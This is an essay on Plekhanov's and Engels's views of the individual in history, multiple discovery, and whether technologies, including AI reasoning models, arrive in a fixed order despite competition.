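France fought the Seven Years' War (1756–63) as Austria's ally and lost its best colonies. Plekhanov repeats the story that Madame de Pompadour, Louis XV's mistress, had pressed for the alliance because the Austrian ruler Maria Theresa flattered her in a letter. Pompadour also protected an incompetent general, Soubise. At Villinghausen, he heard his colleague Broglie's gunfire but did not go to help him, although they had arranged that he would. After the French defeat at Rossbach, the public sent Pompadour so many abusive letters about Soubise that she stopped sleeping, but she kept him in his post.

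Plekhanov accepts that Pompadour made defeat more likely and that the loss of the colonies affected the French economy. But he thinks France was weak regardless of her influence. A decaying aristocracy held all the high commands, officers left guard duty to go dancing, and the army had three times as many pack horses as saddle horses. Pompadour's power also depended on the king's, and the French public had no means of making either of them dismiss a general. If the king's cook had shared the king's weakness for women, the cook's weakness would have had no historical significance. Plekhanov concludes that a person's character affects society only where, and as far as, the organisation of society allows.

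France's institutions explain why the king's whims had such large effects, but not why he had those whims. Plekhanov himself says that the same social development could have produced a king with a different attitude to women, so how the king used his power depended partly on him.

General Buturlin's hesitation is harder to explain by a fixed trend. In August 1761 Austrian and Russian troops surrounded Frederick II of Prussia in Silesia. Buturlin, the Russian commander, faced him for twenty days and then withdrew most of his army. A few months later the Russian empress died, and her successor, who revered Frederick, took Russia out of the war. Plekhanov calls this an accident of the second degree. Buturlin's appointment may have been accidental even in relation to Russia's development, and had nothing to do with Prussia's.

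Plekhanov admits that Prussian history might have gone differently under a bolder Russian general, but replies only that the effects of the accident depended on social and political conditions in Prussia and its neighbours. No doubt they did, but Prussia went on to unify Germany in 1871, so a great deal may have depended on those twenty days. A defender can say that German industry would have grown under some other government. This is plausible, but it makes the "trend" so general that which state led central Europe counts as a detail.

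### A brick and a bullet

Plekhanov's argument is stronger for the French Revolution. He argues that if a falling brick had killed Robespierre in January 1793, someone else, perhaps a lesser man, would have led his party, and it would probably still have defeated its rivals, the Girondins. It would also soon have lost power, because its supporters among the people were not ready to hold power for long. The party actually fell on 27 July 1794. Plekhanov names alternative months from about late April to mid-November, so on his account Robespierre's earlier death could have moved the date by three or four months either way.

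He then supposes that a bullet had killed Bonaparte at the battle of Arcole in November 1796. Other generals would still have won, though less brilliantly, since France had the best soldiers in Europe. By 1799 the government could not keep order, and the bourgeoisie wanted what the politician Sieyès called a "good sword" to restore it. People discussed Moreau, MacDonald and Bernadotte for the role before they mentioned Bonaparte. This is the best evidence in the essay, because it shows that contemporaries saw other candidates.

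Plekhanov says a dictator more peaceful than Napoleon might not have turned all of Europe against himself. He would then have died in his palace rather than in exile, and the Bourbon kings would not have returned. The bourgeoisie would have tired of him too, and Louis-Philippe, who became king in 1830, might have taken the throne in 1820 or 1825. Plekhanov thinks the internal life of France would have been much the same.

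His argument depends heavily on the words "internal life of France". In his letter to Borgius, Engels says that only the revolutionary and Napoleonic wars ended the political paralysis that had held Germany back since 1648. A peaceful dictator in Paris would have fought fewer of these wars, and the Prussian reform of 1807 might have come much later. A substitute who suited the French bourgeoisie could therefore still have made a great difference to Prussian serfs.

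### Engels on Napoleon

In the same letter, Engels says it was pure chance that Napoleon in particular became the military dictator whom France's exhausting wars had made necessary. Without Napoleon, he argues, another man would have filled the place. The substitute might be better or worse, but "in the long run he is sure to be found". As proof, Engels says that such a man has always appeared when one was needed, and he lists Caesar, Augustus and Cromwell.

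A list like this contains only successes, because when a society needs a leader and nobody suitable appears, there is no name to record. France badly needed competent generals in the Seven Years' War, but it gave command of an army to the incompetent Soubise. In *The Hero in History*, the American philosopher Sidney Hook (1943) recalls that William James teased Herbert Spencer about this kind of reasoning. James asked whether another mother in Stratford would have given birth to a duplicate Shakespeare if the first had died in infancy. Hook objects that a social need may be necessary for a great man to appear, but nothing guarantees that it is sufficient.

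In *The Philosophy of History and Necessity*, A.A.B. (1943) defends the Marxists against Hook. He argues that feudalism was bound to follow Rome's economic impasse, with or without the barbarian invasions, and that historical necessity can be proved only by checking whether society has moved as Marx predicted. But even if every stage of history had followed in Marx's order, that would not show that a suitable leader appears whenever a society needs one.

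Engels has a better example in the materialist theory of history itself, because more than one person discovered it. Several French and English historians were working towards it before Marx, and the American anthropologist Lewis Henry Morgan later reached it independently. But Morgan published *Ancient Society* in 1877, thirty years after *The Poverty of Philosophy*, so without Marx the theory might have appeared decades later.

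### The optical illusion

Plekhanov explains why people find it hard to believe that Napoleon was replaceable. Once Napoleon had become military ruler, he kept every other general out of that role, so nobody saw what they would have done in it. The social forces that raised him and kept him in power then look like his personal strength, which Plekhanov calls an optical illusion. He finds a milder form of it in intellectual life, where a thinker who solves a problem diverts others to different problems. If that thinker had died first, one of the others might have solved it.

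He supports this with the careers of Napoleon's fellow commanders. In 1789 Lannes was a dyer, Bessières a barber, Augereau a fencing master and Jourdan a peddler. The Revolution opened high commands to such men, and if the old order had survived, nobody would have suspected that they had military talent. In Plekhanov's view, talented people can have great influence only if their talent suits the needs of the time better than anyone else's and society doesn't prevent them from using it. Bonaparte himself would have died an obscure officer if the old order had lasted another seventy-five years.

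The list makes it likely that France had plenty of good generals to choose from. The illusion alone isn't evidence of this, because the historical record would look the same if Napoleon had been irreplaceable. Hannah Arendt described an opposite illusion in "Truth and Politics" (1967), in a passage that the historian Terence Renaud quotes. In retrospect, she wrote, every sequence of events looks as though it could not have happened otherwise, because what happened has eliminated the alternatives. To decide which illusion is at work, a historian needs separate evidence about the alternatives, such as the names people were discussing in 1799.

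Plekhanov is less careful about art. If Raphael, Michelangelo and Leonardo had died as infants, he says, Italian art would have been less perfect but would have followed the same general trend. He allows that the deaths of several talented people might leave a trend without any remarkable expression, but only if the trend was too shallow to produce new talent. He says a trend's depth depends on its importance to the class whose tastes it expresses. Unless historians can measure that importance in advance, they can call any failed trend shallow afterwards, and no case could count against his claim.

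### What his concessions leave of the fixed trend

Plekhanov uses the example of Louis-Philippe to concede that individuals can bring an outcome forward by five or ten years. He adds that such changes might have had some influence on the political and economic life of Europe. So his claim that the trend is fixed does not extend to its timing.

Plekhanov also says that personal qualities can't directly change the state of the productive forces, except perhaps a talent for technical improvements, discoveries and inventions. He treats this concession as minor, since Sainte-Beuve wasn't thinking of inventors. But the productive forces are Plekhanov's general cause, which limits what all individuals can do. If an inventor can change them directly, an individual cause is helping to shape the general one.

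To keep the trend fixed, Plekhanov therefore needs inventors to be replaceable too. He says only that B, C or D "might have" solved A's problem, which is much weaker than saying they would have. Multiple discovery, in which two people independently make the same discovery, is better evidence, but a replacement can still arrive late, and delays can add up. If each of four inventions depends on the one before, and at every step the likely inventor dies and a successor needs five more years, the fourth invention arrives twenty years late, although the order hasn't changed.

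Over a long enough period, untimely deaths and lucky early discoveries may roughly cancel out. Even then, Plekhanov's argument supports only the claim that a society will eventually get certain inventions and institutions, perhaps in a certain order. It gives no reason to think that their dates are fixed, and it leaves their form largely open, since he accepts that individuals can change the particular features of events.

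### Why act if the outcome is certain?

Critics of Marxism asked why anyone would form a party to bring about an inevitable revolution, when nobody forms one to bring about an eclipse of the moon. Plekhanov answers that human action is not among the causes of an eclipse, but it is among the causes of a revolution. He puts the point as arithmetic. Suppose that an event will happen at time T if a sum of circumstances S is present by then, and that S includes a supporter's own work, a. If the supporter hears that the event is inevitable and goes to sleep, and someone else contributes work b in his place, the circumstances at time T are:

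S − a + b

Plekhanov imagines a man who wants an event to happen, hears a forecast that it is inevitable, and goes to sleep instead of working for it. If someone else steps in and contributes as much as he would have, the event happens on time. If nobody steps in, it comes later, less fully or not at all. The sleeper's mistake is failing to subtract his own contribution. The forecaster is also mistaken, unless he allowed for the sleeper's laziness and for everyone who works harder because they believe they will win.

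This refutes fatalism, but it fits badly with the rest of the essay. If a replacement would do the work equally well, the sleeper's absence doesn't harm the cause, and he has no reason to get up for the sake of the outcome. If nobody would replace him, his effort matters, but then the event was never certain regardless of his decision. And if all the supporters count on replacements, none of them will act. The two firms made the same mistake when each blamed the other for a system they could have stopped together.

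Plekhanov also argues from psychology that people who see themselves as instruments of necessity can't stop themselves from acting and don't want to. He points to the Puritans, who believed that God had predestined everything and were more energetic than any other party in seventeenth-century England. Cromwell called his actions the fruits of God's will and kept winning battles. These examples show that belief in necessity is compatible with great energy, but not that it usually produces energy, since historians write more about energetic believers than about resigned ones.

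Plekhanov thinks the same belief will discourage some opponents and drive others to desperate resistance. He treats the discouragement as one more circumstance that favours the event. He doesn't draw the conclusion, but it follows that claiming an event is inevitable can help bring it about, even if its opponents could have won had they kept fighting.

Shaw (1988), in *Plekhanov on the role of the individual in history*, finds Plekhanov's treatment of free will unsatisfactory and the issue largely irrelevant to Marxism. He thinks better of Plekhanov's account of how much individuals explain. This judgment seems right, because the subtraction works whether or not the sleeper's will is free. The serious question is how often b equals a.

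### Lenin in 1917

The most famous test of this question came nineteen years after the essay. When Lenin returned to Petrograd in April 1917, about a month after the fall of the Tsar, the other leading Bolsheviks believed Russia had to complete a bourgeois revolution first. Lenin told them to prepare for a working-class government. Leon Trotsky, in *The History of the Russian Revolution*, says none of the leaders had dared to reach this conclusion before Lenin arrived. Lenin had won by the end of the month, when the opposition at a party conference of 149 delegates got no more than seven votes on the main disputed questions.

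Trotsky thought that Lenin did not create the revolution but shortened a crisis that was coming anyway. Many Bolshevik workers already wanted their class to take power and lacked only the theory to defend their position. But Trotsky would not say that the party would have found the right course without Lenin. War and revolution left it little time, and a divided party might have missed its chance "for years". He concludes that a party trains its leaders over decades and cannot replace them at will. Trotsky was Stalin's enemy and had a motive to stress how wrong Stalin and the others had been, but his admission is more credible because, as a Marxist, he had no motive to exaggerate the importance of one man.

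Hook went further, arguing that the revolution of February 1917 was inevitable but that October's depended on Lenin. He distinguished "eventful" men from "event-making" ones. According to a review in The Spectator (1945), an eventful man changes history without any heroic qualities, as the emperor Constantine did by his conversion, while an event-making man changes it because of his exceptional qualities. Buturlin was eventful, since his influence came only from hesitating in the right place. Lenin was event-making if it took his particular abilities to change the party's course in a month.

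Plekhanov's remark about the king's cook applies well to Buturlin, whose influence came mostly from his position, but less well to Lenin. Lenin also needed a party, discontented workers and a weak government, but other Bolshevik leaders had all of these and were pursuing a different course.

A review in The New York Review of Books concludes that if October depended on one man, it was a matter of luck, and so it can't have been historically necessary. The Marxist George Novack answers this kind of objection in *Understanding History*. He grants that the conditions for a great event come together by accident at any given moment, and says that their meeting is necessary only in the long run. This has the same fault as Engels's "last instance", because it sets no time limit. It also leaves out what happened in the meantime. The government that October brought to power carried out the Five-Year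 Plans, so if Lenin was irreplaceable that April, his journey affected how Russia built its heavy industry.

### What makes a person replaceable

A person can be replaceable for one result and not for another. Someone else will bring about the same result if rivals are able to do so, want to, and can act before the opportunity closes. France in 1799 met all three conditions for the restoration of order. It had several ambitious generals, any of them would have been glad to take power, and the Republic was collapsing slowly enough to give them time. Napoleon may not have been replaceable for the conquest of Europe, because another dictator might have preferred peace.

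The Bolsheviks had other able leaders in April 1917, but they did not want what Lenin wanted, and because of the war they had little time to change their minds. In Silesia the third condition, timing, was decisive. If the Russians had sent a bolder general the following spring, he would have come too late, because by then Russia had a ruler who admired Frederick.

Timing also determines how far a replacement can make up for the loss of an individual. If one person would finish at time t₁ and the next at t₂, losing the first delays the result by t₂ − t₁, provided that the opportunity is still open at t₂. If it has closed, the result is lost until another opportunity comes, if one ever does. In the hypothetical case of the two laboratories, the opportunity stayed open while Laboratory B caught up, so A's cancellation delayed the result by only two years. Inventors are probably easier to replace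 than generals or revolutionaries because what one inventor fails to discover is usually still there for the next to find.

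## Whether technologies arrive in a fixed order whoever develops them

If one inventor can usually stand in for another, technologies should appear in much the same order whoever develops them. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, hold this view. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which people can delay with barriers but can't keep from the valley floor. They have a commercial interest in this conclusion, and the essay ends with an invitation to apply for jobs at the company, but their argument deserves an answer on its merits. It runs roughly as follows:

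- Each invention depends on earlier ones.
- An invention appears soon after its prerequisites exist.
- Separate people, and even separate societies, arrive at the same inventions.
- So the order of inventions, and roughly their dates, don't depend on who chooses to develop them.

### What prerequisites can settle

Inventions depend on earlier ones. People had to learn to grind lenses before they could build a telescope. Barnett and colleagues call the network of such dependencies the "tech tree" and say that people discover it rather than design it. In Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree*, Étienne Fortier-Dubois traces the term to two games in which some technologies unlock others: the 1980 board game *Civilization* and the 1991 computer game that made the term popular.

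The economist Robert Heilbroner had made a more careful case for a fixed sequence almost sixty years earlier, in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He argued that the steam-mill followed the hand-mill because it was the next stage on a single path of advance. In his account, a society's stock of knowledge and what its industries can make keep it on this path. Hero of Alexandria built a small steam device in antiquity, but a useful steam engine needed large, reasonably accurate iron cylinders, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton still had trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder in the eighteenth century. Many industries also have to change together to support one new machine, which takes capital that a society accumulates slowly.

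Heilbroner offered three pieces of evidence for a fixed order: different inventors often come up with the same thing at the same time, technology rarely leaps ahead, and scientists can predict in general terms what it will be able to do in 25 or 50 years. He called this evidence suggestive and warned that it is easy to mistake a sequence for a cause.

Dependence between technologies rules out some orders of arrival and leaves the rest open. The telescope and the steam engine don't depend on each other, so either could have come first. Five inventions that share the same prerequisites but don't depend on one another can arrive in 120 different orders (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1).

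It settles even less about dates. If an invention has several prerequisites, its date T is

T = (date of the last prerequisite) + d

where d is the wait before somebody makes it. The dates are independent of people's choices only if d is short, or at least much the same, whoever is in charge. Heilbroner did not claim this. He said that nobody could draw up a timetable of future discoveries, and he gave an example of a long wait that depended on policy. Interchangeable parts appeared first in France and then independently in England, but neither country's government or market took enough interest. They succeeded in America, mainly because the government supported them and because labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions.

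One of his footnotes is also evidence against a single avenue of development. To show that inventions cluster, he quoted the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan's count of 21 basically different means of flying, four ways to make uranium explosive and 20 or 30 methods of birth control. With 21 ways to fly, people were very likely to achieve flight, but it could have taken many different forms.

### Counting multiple discoveries

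Multiple discovery is the main evidence that if one inventor doesn't develop a technology, another soon will. Barnett and colleagues give three cases. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process still used to produce the world's aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a telephone patent and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice of nearly the same design.

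In "Are Inventions Inevitable?" (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people seemed to have made independently. Four people found sunspots in 1611, for example, and two liquefied oxygen in 1877. Ogburn and Thomas drew their cases from histories of the sciences and of mechanical invention. They tried to leave out cases where one person had contributed much more than the other, which is why the circulation of the blood is not on the list.

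For "Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery" (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton and Elinor Barber examined 264 multiples, which are discoveries made independently by more than one person. Two people made the discovery in 179 cases, three in 51, and between four and nine in the rest. Merton concluded that multiples are in principle the normal pattern and that discoveries made only once need special explanation. He thought even geniuses fit this pattern. Lord Kelvin made at least 32 discoveries that other people also made, although it took many other scientists to make them all. If Kelvin had died young, science would still have got his results, though probably later.

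Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, reports that the psychologist Dean Simonton later combined Ogburn and Thomas's list with others to reach 1,546 cases. Kelly thinks that if history were rerun, the same inventions would appear in a very similar order.

The legal scholar Mark Lemley reviewed the histories of famous inventions in "The Myth of the Sole Inventor" (2012) and found that two or more teams had reached nearly all of them at about the same time, with exceptions such as discoveries that began with an accident. In an earlier study of patent lawsuits, he and Christopher Cotropia found that only about one complaint in ten alleged that the defendant had copied the invention. Most defendants had apparently developed it themselves, although plaintiffs have less reason to allege copying because they can win without proving it.

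### What the lists leave out

A list of multiples has the same gap as Engels's list of leaders, because it omits inventions that nobody made. It also omits inventions that a single person made centuries after they became possible.

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price gave an idea of how many discoveries might be missing. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) he imagined 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random. The probability that exactly k men reach for a given apple is roughly

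P(k) = e^−m · m^k / k!

where m is the average number of men per apple, in this case 1. His figures come close to Merton's:

| People who make the same discovery | Price's model, per 1,000 possible discoveries | Merton's list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | not counted |
| 1 | 368 | not counted |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |

The model predicts fewer than one case with six or more discoverers, but Merton had 11, so some discoveries were probably much more obvious than others. Price also chose the number of apples to suit the data. Still, chance alone produces about as many pairs and triples as Merton found, even though people in the model miss more than a third of the discoveries they could have made. Of the discoveries they do make, 58% have only one discoverer. The model casts doubt only on whether discoveries arrive promptly, because someone else can still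 make the missed ones later.

Merton and Ogburn argued that a discovery credited to one person may be a multiple that publication cut short, because people who hear of an invention have no reason to invent it again. Some single discoveries do turn out to be multiples. Henry Cavendish found what is now Ohm's law in 1781, 46 years before Georg Ohm published it, but left it in his notebooks. However, treating single discoveries as hidden multiples by default would make the theory impossible to disprove. The theory needs evidence that somebody else was working on the same problem.

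Some discoveries on these lists were made many years apart. By Merton's count, about a fifth of his multiples fell within a single year, but about a third were ten or more years apart. Ogburn and Thomas list Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity, which he presented in 1865 and three other botanists reached in 1900. The discovery looks inevitable by 1900 because three people made it that year, but Mendel's work shows that it had been possible for at least 35 years.

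Ether is an even clearer example. Chemists could make it from about 1540, but surgeons and dentists began to use it as an anaesthetic only in the 1840s, when several people did so within a few years. A patient who needed an amputation in 1700 could have had ether if somebody had thought of using it, so the drug's availability does not explain why its use began in the 1840s.

The Romans may have missed some inventions that were within their reach. *Romae Industriae* includes Jason Crawford's explanation that they had no industrial revolution because they were not far enough along the tech tree, and it lists inventions they lacked. Some, such as cast iron, needed furnaces and skills that the Romans didn't have. But they worked wood and leather well and had plenty of horses and thread, so it is harder to say what stopped them from making a horse collar or a spinning wheel.

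Two inventors who live in the same society are also hard to treat as independent. Bell and Gray were both trying to send several telegraph messages down one wire, because telegraph companies would pay well for it. Whittle and von Ohain worked in countries that both wanted faster aircraft. The fact that each pair reached the same invention is good evidence that either man was replaceable, but it doesn't show whether the same machine would have come at the same time if nobody had been paying for it.

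### The Aztecs and the Spaniards

Isolated societies would be a much better test, since they don't sell to the same customers or learn from the same textbooks. Barnett and colleagues compare the Aztecs with the Spaniards who landed in Mexico in 1519, whose ancestors had been separated for more than 10,000 years. They report that both societies had irrigation, terraced fields, street grids, the number zero, dyed cotton, currency, monumental stone buildings, monarchs, nobles, tax officials and professional armies. They infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a society's problems.

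Some of these parallels are impressive, since farming and cities arose separately in the Americas. Others are weaker. Zero was invented independently by Indians and by earlier peoples of Central America, not by the Spaniards, and it reached Europe from India through Arabic mathematics. Aztec money was largely cacao beans and cotton cloth.

The differences matter as much as the similarities. The Aztecs had no iron tools, ocean-going ships or carts. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay animals, so they knew the principle, but they had no draught animals to pull a vehicle. Ogburn himself thought people had probably invented the wheel only once. The Inca ran an empire of perhaps ten million people without a conventional script, keeping their accounts on knotted cords.

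A determinist can explain most of this by geography. The lack of oxen was not a choice, and it would have made carts much less useful in any society. The determinist can therefore still claim that choices matter little, but has to give up the claim about timing. Writing appeared in Mesopotamia by about 3200 BC and in Central America more than 2,000 years later. Societies may still converge eventually despite a gap that long, but their convergence can't be used to predict when a technology will arrive.

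The comparison with animals has the same limits. Barnett and colleagues point out that vertebrates and octopuses evolved very similar eyes separately. But the nerve fibres in a vertebrate eye run in front of the retina and leave a blind spot, while those in an octopus eye run behind it. The two groups therefore evolved the same capability in different forms, and they did so at different times.

### Which societies count

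Anyone who compares societies also has to decide which ones to include. *No True Scotland* (Maas, 2026), part of a series on how far technological history could have gone differently, collects cases of unusual development, such as the North American city of Cahokia, which had a complex hierarchy but no writing. Determinists often reply that such societies were not properly technological. Maas thinks this reply makes their theory impossible to refute.

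He tests several definitions of civilisation. If a civilisation is by definition a society with monumental buildings, roads and a standing army, it is circular to say that all civilisations converge on them. This objection applies to the Aztec comparison, because several of the shared features are the ones that lead people to call both societies civilisations. If the test is lasting monuments, the result depends on whether a society's buildings rot or burn. The Kushan built wooden towers of 400 feet or more near modern Peshawar in the second century, and lightning eventually destroyed them.

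The most serious proposal is to count only societies on the way to the industrial revolution. Heilbroner leaned in this direction. In 1967 he limited technological determinism mainly to market societies, where competition guides invention but public control of technology is weak, and he later wrote that technical change before capitalism looks more contingent. Maas replies that historians disagree about what caused the industrial revolution. Those who credit cheap coal will pick out different earlier inventions as essential than those who credit the printing press. He proposes admitting the unusual cases and then weighing each one.

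That rule is fairer, but admitting a case doesn't make it informative about AI. Pacific islanders' stick charts for navigation show that people can solve a problem in a surprising way, but they are little evidence about firms that compete for the same customers, hire from the same universities and buy the same chips. If Heilbroner was right about markets, the fixed order comes from an institution, and a society could loosen that order by changing the institution.

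### Rare events and ordinary delays

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that if the history of life were rerun from an early point, a tiny change would make it turn out completely differently. In *Are Technologies Inevitable*, the economist Matt Clancy asks whether the same is true of technology. One argument for Gould's view is that a few events have enormous effects. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm and did not report an attack. If he had, a nuclear war might have followed, and the computers of the next few decades would have come much later or not at all.

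Whether such events make the whole tree unpredictable depends on how delays add up. Suppose that a technology needs n inventions in a row, and that each comes after a separate wait with an average of μ years and a standard deviation of σ years, which measures how much the waits typically vary. Then

average total = nμ, standard deviation of the total = σ√n

With 25 inventions, and μ and σ both equal to 4 years, the total is about 100 years, give or take 20. Each wait is very uncertain, but the total is much less so in proportion, because short and long waits partly cancel out. Determinists' confidence about the long run rests on this arithmetic.

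The argument fails if one wait can be far longer than all the others together. A war that set industry back by 500 years would outweigh the other 24 delays combined. It also fails if the waits are connected, so that one bad government or long depression delays everything at once. Petrov's decision is therefore a good objection to the claim that advanced technology was bound to arrive, but a poor one to the claim that ordinary decisions mostly shift dates in a world that avoids catastrophe.

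Some determinists accept much of this. In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller agrees that how people produce things largely shapes their society. Rice, for instance, needs shared irrigation, while wheat suits family farms. But Keller denies that the stream metaphor implies helplessness, since water can also stay frozen in a glacier for a million years. The path matters even when the end is fixed. In Keller's view, Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada became independent slowly and peacefully, while the partition of India displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands.

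Others think people can change the order itself. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, who co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs, defends differential development, or speeding up some technologies relative to others. Prerequisites allow this when neither technology depends on the other. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, adds that humanity coordinates badly now but might learn to do better, and could then choose its path through the tech tree.

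### GPT-4 and the supply of chips

As an example from AI, Barnett and colleagues infer from the chip maker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 existed only from about 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 about two years later, in 2022.

The example supports them up to a point. Google was not far behind OpenAI. Its PaLM model of April 2022 used about an eighth as much training compute as GPT-4, by outside estimates, and by March 2024, a year after GPT-4's release, Google and Anthropic were both selling models roughly as capable. If OpenAI had never existed, someone would very probably have built such a model within a few years.

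But this is one case, chosen after the wait was known to be short. The date of 2020 also needs explaining. Nvidia had developed its chips mainly for video games, and in 2012 researchers in Toronto used two of its gaming cards to train AlexNet, the image-recognition model that started the boom in neural networks. Without millions of people who wanted better graphics, the hardware would probably have been worse and more expensive in 2020. Gaming hardware and neural networks came together by accident, in Plekhanov's sense, because neither development led to the other. The date when a prerequisite arrives can thus depend on consumers' tastes, even if the invention that needs it then follows quickly.

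### How quickly rivals catch up

Since GPT-4, rivals have usually caught up much faster. In November 2024 Epoch AI compared models benchmark by benchmark and found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months. In October 2025 it used its capabilities index to estimate an average lag of about three months.

The lead on that index also moves between firms. OpenAI led when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, Google took the lead with Gemini 3 Pro that November, and Anthropic held it a year later, though OpenAI drew level again within days. No firm can train a frontier model from scratch in a few days, so OpenAI must have been working towards that level before it saw Anthropic's score. This is about as close as AI comes to Bell and Gray's simultaneous work on the telephone.

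Reasoning models give a more detailed record. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. It had trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a system produces many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Rivals released models of the same kind within months:

| Model | Developer | Release | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
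| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 165 |

Four other companies offered a reasoning model within five months. The models were not all equally good, and release dates show only roughly when each laboratory had the method working.

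### Imitation or independent discovery

A short lag would support the fixed order if the rivals had been about to make the same discovery anyway, but it is much weaker evidence if they copied. Suppose that laboratory A reaches a capability at time t₁ and laboratory B at t₂, and that B would have reached it at t₃ if A had never done so. The observed lag is t₂ − t₁, but without A the capability would have arrived t₃ − t₁ later. If B learned from A, t₃ is later than t₂, so the lag could be four months when the delay without A would have been two years. The lag can also overstate the delay if B stopped its own work when A succeeded first, but AI firms seldom leave a profitable product to a competitor.

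A laboratory can copy a rival by reading a published method, hiring someone who knows a secret one, or training its own model on the answers of the rival's model, which is called distillation. In DeepSeek's experiments, distillation worked better than applying reinforcement learning directly to a model of the same size. A 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model fine-tuned on answers from DeepSeek's R1 model solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard mathematics competition, compared with 47% for direct reinforcement learning.

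The least visible way developers influence each other is by showing that something works. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its lead. But it announced that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, and it published graphs in which results improved with more training and with more time spent on each answer. A rival unsure whether to spend millions on this approach now had evidence that it worked.

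The evidence is mixed on whether DeepSeek developed R1 independently of OpenAI. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, DeepSeek published the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used for R1, so it was already working in this direction. In one version of its experiment, it started from a base model and rewarded little more than correct final answers in the right format. The score on the same competition rose from 15.6% to 71%, which suggests that the method worked without a rival's reasoning to copy. However, OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. DeepSeek later denied doing this deliberately, but accepted that the web pages in its training data might have included text from OpenAI's models.

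The two Chinese laboratories that published on the same day, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, had both given up the elaborate search procedures that many outsiders thought o1 used, and both found that a simpler method was enough. They could not have copied this from OpenAI's announcement, which did not describe the procedure in that detail. The problem itself seems to have led them to a similar solution. But the coincidence cannot show that either would have tried so hard, so soon, if o1 had not come first.

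Records that predate a rival's announcement, such as dated experiments, internal plans and orders for computing time, would be better evidence. Researchers could also compare, across many discoveries, how long rivals take to catch up when a firm publishes a method and when it keeps the method secret. If rivals catch up just as fast in both cases, they are probably finding the method themselves. Shared quirks would suggest copying, since developers working independently would be unlikely to produce the same ones. For example, DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT, although it could have picked that up from the many ChatGPT conversations on the web.

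The cleanest test would be a discovery that one laboratory kept secret and another later made without hearing of it. Laboratories could reveal such cases by opening their old records once the secrets had lost their value. James Clerk Maxwell revealed similar cases when he published Cavendish's notebooks in 1879.

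## Whether competition leaves any room to refuse a technology

When rivals can catch up within months, a firm or country that refuses a technology soon faces others that use it. In "On Technological Determinism" (2015), Allan Dafoe argues that this pressure explains why technology so often seems to develop by itself, a theory he calls military-economic adaptationism. He holds that people can refuse almost any technology, but those who refuse one that brings wealth or military power tend to lose out to those who accept it.

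### How competition selects technologies

Societies differ in the technologies they use and how they organise themselves around them, for reasons of taste, religion and politics as well as efficiency. Those whose arrangements produce more wealth or military strength can conquer their neighbours, outgrow them or outbid them for resources, and neighbours who anticipate this copy those arrangements. Over many generations, the surviving societies come to resemble each other in whatever affects wealth and power. This can happen even if nobody intends it and most people dislike it.

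Competition can spread a technology without any conquest, because states copy their rivals. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, Dafoe compared this to aircraft design. Engineers test wings in a wind tunnel rather than build one plane after another to see which ones crash. Governments likewise try to imagine what a stronger rival could do to them, and change course before it happens.

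The theory includes a social process comparable to natural selection, which Elster found missing from Cohen's account of Marx. It is also narrower than Cohen's account, because competition can explain only features that help a society survive or prosper. It may explain why nearly every army has firearms, but not why the British drive on the left.

Engels counted each person's push at its full strength, but Dafoe thinks the rest of the system often pushes back. If one country closes its cotton mills, for instance, the price of cloth rises and mills elsewhere expand. With w for the original push and k for the fraction of it that others cancel, the final change in the outcome is

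ΔR = (1 − k) · w

Engels's sum is the case where k is zero. If k is 1, the effort achieves nothing in the end. This is another form of Plekhanov's question about substitutes. Dafoe adds a reason to expect k to be high whenever a technology gives its users an advantage over everyone else.

How long a country can hold out depends on the size of that advantage. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and the one that refuses a technology grows by 2% a year. If the other grows by 3% a year, its economy will be twice as large as the first country's after 71 years. If it grows by 12% a year, this will take about seven and a half years. A country could live with the slower divergence for a couple of generations, but the faster one would be obvious within two terms of most governments.

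### Why the scale of analysis matters

Dafoe's main condition is that the theory applies to large scales. A historian who studies one engineering firm over ten years will find people arguing, changing their minds and pursuing dead ends. One who compares civilisations over a thousand years will find that nearly all ended up with metal tools, writing and guns. Dafoe thinks both can be right. He told 80,000 Hours that scholars who study events up close tend to conclude that choices matter, while those who study long periods tend towards determinism. He compares them to scientists who study waves. Those who have shown that wind and falling rocks disturb the water would be wrong to dismiss a colleague who notices that the sea also rises and falls with the moon.

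The analogy is fair, but physicists eventually explained the tides and can now predict them to the minute, whereas military-economic adaptationism does not predict when changes will happen. The theory also depends on how strong the competition is, and Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined greatly in modern times, although warnings about falling behind an adversary still influence politicians. Dafoe now works on safety and governance at Google DeepMind, one of the competitors in AI, but he developed the theory years before he joined.

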